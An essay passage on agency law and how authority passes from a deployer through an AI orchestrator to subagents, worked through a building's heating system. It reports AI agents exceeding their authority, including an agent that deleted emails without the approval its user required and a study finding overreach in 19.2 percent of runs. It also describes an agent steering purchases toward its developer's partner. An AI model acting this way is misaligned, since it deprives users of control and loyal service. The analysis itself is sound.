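Copying the same scope to every subagent can still go wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorises a business trip to London with a total budget of $4,000. Suppose an orchestrator assigns the flights to one subagent and the hotel to another, and gives each the $4,000 limit. Together they could spend $8,000 without either exceeding its limit. If the flights cost $2,600, the orchestrator has only $1,400 left to pass on for everything else. A subagent cannot tell from a valid-looking limit how much of it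 others have already used.

### Paying for acts that nobody authorised

A deployer's liability for an act does not show that the deployer authorised it. This is clearest when the deployer had forbidden the act. In *Limpus*, the omnibus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival, although it had forbidden him to do so. If liability created authority, the company would have authorised what it had forbidden, and its ban would have had no effect.

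When an employer and employee dispute who should bear a loss, courts treat the employer's liability separately from the employee's authority. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was liable to the father, but the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse it. The company's liability to the father did not mean that the driver had been entitled to do what he did.

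Apparent authority produces the same mismatch. One of OpenAI's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that is authorised to offer deals. A customer orders it to sell a car for $1, and it should refuse. But suppose the dealer had set a minimum of $20,000 and the chatbot offered the car for $19,000. A customer who accepted might well be able to hold the dealer to that price, because the dealer had put the chatbot there to make offers and nothing about this one looked wrong. No sensible customer would believe an offer of $1. The chatbot had no permission to offer either price, but the dealer's liability depends on what the customer could reasonably believe.

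Liability can also fall on someone who has no say. An insurer that pays the tenant's $100,000 does not gain a right to direct the manager's orchestrator. Similarly, a parent who guarantees a student's rent cannot order the boiler serviced.

### Having authority when nobody will pay

A party can also have authority when it cannot pay damages. A management company with no money can still tell its caretaker to lower the heating. If the caretaker makes a mistake, the tenant may have nobody worth suing, but the caretaker still had permission to be in the boiler room.

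The argument has even more trouble with harm caused without fault. A manager that took every reasonable precaution may owe the tenant nothing in negligence. If authority came from liability, the manager would lose authority over its own heating by being careful.

A defender of the argument could reply that "answers for" does not have to mean "pays". A careful or bankrupt deployer can still be taken to court and made to explain itself. The premise would then require only that an identifiable person, subject to the law, be answerable for the orchestrator. This premise is better because it covers both the careful deployer and the insolvent one. The omnibus driver is still a counterexample, though, because the company had to answer for what he did in every sense, even though he had no permission to do it.

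### The subagent has to decide first

Timing is also a problem, because a court may need two years to decide whether the manager is liable for turning off the heat, and the result may depend on whether the building is in California or Texas. The subagent has perhaps a second to act, so even a perfect rule linking authority to liability would be useless to it at that point.

The grant itself would be a more useful guide, but the subagent often cannot see it. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly granted its authority. A password for the manager's account may show that a command came through that account, but not whether the manager permitted the command.

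Labels inside an AI system have the same weakness. According to the 2025 Model Spec, the surrounding application decides whether a message counts as coming from a developer, a user or a tool. If the software puts an orchestrator's message in the user's slot, the subagent will give it a user's authority. The label shows where the software put the message, which may not match what a person agreed to.

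Limits can also disappear before they reach the subagent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, authorized an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete, but not to act without her approval. It started deleting them anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent appears to have lost this rule when it compressed her large inbox to fit its memory.

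The same article describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which AI agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. If each of three agents in a chain failed independently at that rate, the chance that all three stayed within their authority would be 0.808³, or about 53 percent. Real chains will differ, since links are not independent and the rate depends heavily on the task. But a subagent at the end of a long chain has good reason not to assume that an instruction still matches what the deployer wanted.

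### What the grant does and what liability does

The argument works better with a different third premise. An orchestrator has no rights of its own over the building, so any authority it has must come from someone who does. Nobody can grant more authority than they have, though they can grant less. So the orchestrator's authority is limited to what the deployer passed on, and would be even if the deployer could never be sued.

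A deployer usually passes on only part of its authority, so "the deployer's authority and no more" slightly overstates what the orchestrator has. The manager may be entitled to send a locksmith into a flat after giving notice, but if it put the orchestrator in charge of the heating alone, the orchestrator would have no authority to send one. The orchestrator can in turn pass on only part of its own authority, by telling one subagent to read temperatures and another to change them.

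Liability affects how carefully the deployer sets these limits. A manager that might owe $100,000 for one frozen flat has a reason to write down which valves the orchestrator may close, and to check later that it closed only those. A shell company with no assets has much less reason to do either. Its orchestrator may have the same written permissions, but a subagent would be sensible to check them more closely, because nobody with money at stake has checked them.

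The first premise still holds as a claim about trust. Cheong and colleagues observe that legal duties and accountability let people trust human agents they can't watch closely. The same reasoning supports giving an accountable deployer the benefit of the doubt when an instruction is unclear. Trust affects how a subagent should read an ambiguous grant of authority, but it doesn't expand the grant. If a manager has forbidden the orchestrator to turn off heat, the orchestrator still may not do so, however well insured the manager is.

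### Adopting an act afterwards

A deployer can sometimes authorise an act after it has happened, by ratifying it. A principal ratifies an act when it accepts what someone did on its behalf without authority. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. A principal can ratify by saying so, or by conduct that only makes sense if it agrees, such as keeping goods that an employee bought without permission.

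A principal generally has to know the important facts to ratify an act, and it cannot accept the favorable parts of a deal and reject the rest. Under California's Civil Code, ratification also cannot retroactively prejudice third parties without their consent.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies the doctrine to companies that offer AI purchasing agents. If such a company exceeded its authority, a court might ask whether the customer ratified its actions. The company is the legal agent in that analysis, which avoids the problem that software cannot be one. When a deployer runs its own orchestrator, no person or company acts as the deployer's agent, so strictly there may be nothing to ratify. A court would probably reach much the same result by treating the deployer's later acceptance of the orchestrator's actions as the deployer's own decision.

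Sebastian Heyneman's trip to Davos shows how close a compromise can come to ratifying an agent's deal. If he had paid for the sponsorship his AI agent had agreed to and used it, he would have ratified the agreement. He eventually paid a much smaller sum to attend, which looks more like a compromise because he never accepted the whole deal.

In the heating case, suppose the manager learns that the orchestrator has turned off the heat in an occupied flat, and leaves it off to save money. The manager has now adopted the act and would find it very hard to argue that the orchestrator exceeded its authority. But if an employee sees only a weekly report of $40 saved, the manager has adopted nothing, because nobody there knows that a tenant has no heat. Silence is also weak evidence of consent when an orchestrator makes 1,000 decisions a winter, because people don't agree to decisions recorded in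 a log they never opened.

When a principal ratifies an act after the fact, the law treats the act as authorised, and the principal is liable for that reason. This reverses the original argument, which infers authority from liability. A subagent deciding what to do now cannot treat the possibility of later ratification as permission.

### Shadow principals

So far, the deployer has been the only source of the orchestrator's authority. Lee (2025) challenges this in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, arguing that the companies that design, build and market AI agents have a persistent and extensive influence over what those agents do, even while the agents supposedly act for their users. Users mostly cannot see this influence, which is incomplete because their instructions matter too. Lee calls the companies shadow principals and argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. Stocker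 and Lehr (2025) had used the same term a few months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, for a wider group that included platforms and advertisers.

The Model Spec gives this description some support. Neither developers nor users can override OpenAI's most basic rules. OpenAI may also insert system messages into a conversation, and the 2025 version accepts that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. A building manager could therefore write a clear grant of authority without knowing everything that affects how the orchestrator interprets it.

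Much of this influence is compatible with a single source of authority. A developer's prohibitions can limit the authority a deployer can grant, but that authority still comes from the deployer, just as a contractor who follows building regulations is still the client's agent.

Lee's challenge is harder to answer when the developer steers choices that the grant leaves open. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase would pass a test based only on the $500 limit. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, as a contractor does by taking a secret commission.

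An orchestrator could choose subagents the same way. If it sends the manager's work to its developer's commercial partners, each subagent receives an instruction that looks like the manager's and is within the budget, but serves the developer. The manager pays for the work and may also be liable if a partner's product floods a flat. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibit a model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal, which would cover a crude version of this, but they would not stop another company from building the preference into its own product.

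Lee proposes adapting agency law rather than discarding it. One adaptation that fits the heating case would impose a duty of loyalty on the developer, because of the influence it keeps, without giving it authority over the manager's affairs. The deployer's grant would still limit what the orchestrator may do, and the developer would have to answer for skewing the orchestrator's choices within that limit. Without such a duty, derivative authority protects the manager against an orchestrator that exceeds its limits, but not against one that stays within them while working for someone else.

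### Three instructions to a subagent

Suppose the manager has written a mandate for its orchestrator. The orchestrator may set the heating in any flat to between 12°C and 20°C, but may turn it off only if a named employee has confirmed that the flat is vacant and the pipes are drained. The manager signs the mandate electronically, and the building-control subagent receives a copy that it can check.

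In the first case, the orchestrator instructs the subagent to lower flat 12's overnight temperature to 14°C. This is within the grant, and the subagent should do it without demanding reasons. The subagent's provider, the business that deployed it, may have stricter rules, such as a limit on how fast the temperature can fall, and those come first. The manager's orchestrator is in the position of a customer of that business.

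In a harder version of that case, the subagent is instructed to turn the heat off and given the employee's confirmation that the flat is vacant and drained. This instruction also appears to be within the grant. But if the meter in flat 12 recorded someone running a shower that morning, the subagent should leave the heat on and ask, because the confirmation may be genuine but wrong, and a valid grant doesn't show that the pipes are empty.

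In the second case, the orchestrator tells the subagent to turn off the heat in flat 12, adding that the flat is occupied but the manager has agreed. The mandate forbids this, and the only evidence of the agreement is the orchestrator's message. That message cannot create apparent authority either, because it did not come from the manager. The subagent should leave the heat on and ask the named employee through a channel that bypasses the orchestrator.

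The mandate plainly doesn't authorise this instruction. A subagent that inferred authority from liability would wrongly conclude that it was authorised, because the manager would probably have to pay for the burst pipes whether or not the manager had agreed.

The employee can then approve only what the manager itself has a right to do. If the request had been to heat the flat to 24°C for a tenant who was ill, her agreement would be a new grant of authority, and the subagent could act on it. But the manager has no right to freeze a tenant out, so she could not approve that. As Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority "never supersedes the law", and the subagent should refuse even if she says yes.

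In the third case, an orchestrator that the subagent has never dealt with asks it to turn off the heat in flat 12. The message includes no mandate and does not identify a deployer. When a person makes a contract for a principal they do not identify, the law usually binds them to it personally, so the other side can enforce it against at least one person. An orchestrator cannot be bound, so the subagent's provider has no one to enforce the contract against.

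Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem, since a third party needs to know who the principal is before deciding whether to deal with them. The subagent can treat the sender as it would any stranger, perhaps by describing its services or quoting a price, but it should not close the valve. Payment in advance would not change that, because it would not show that the sender has any right to control the building.

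The message may still be useful. If the unknown orchestrator reports that water is pouring through the ceiling below flat 12, the subagent can check its own sensors and alert the manager. It doesn't need the sender's authority to do that, because the manager already wants to know about leaks.
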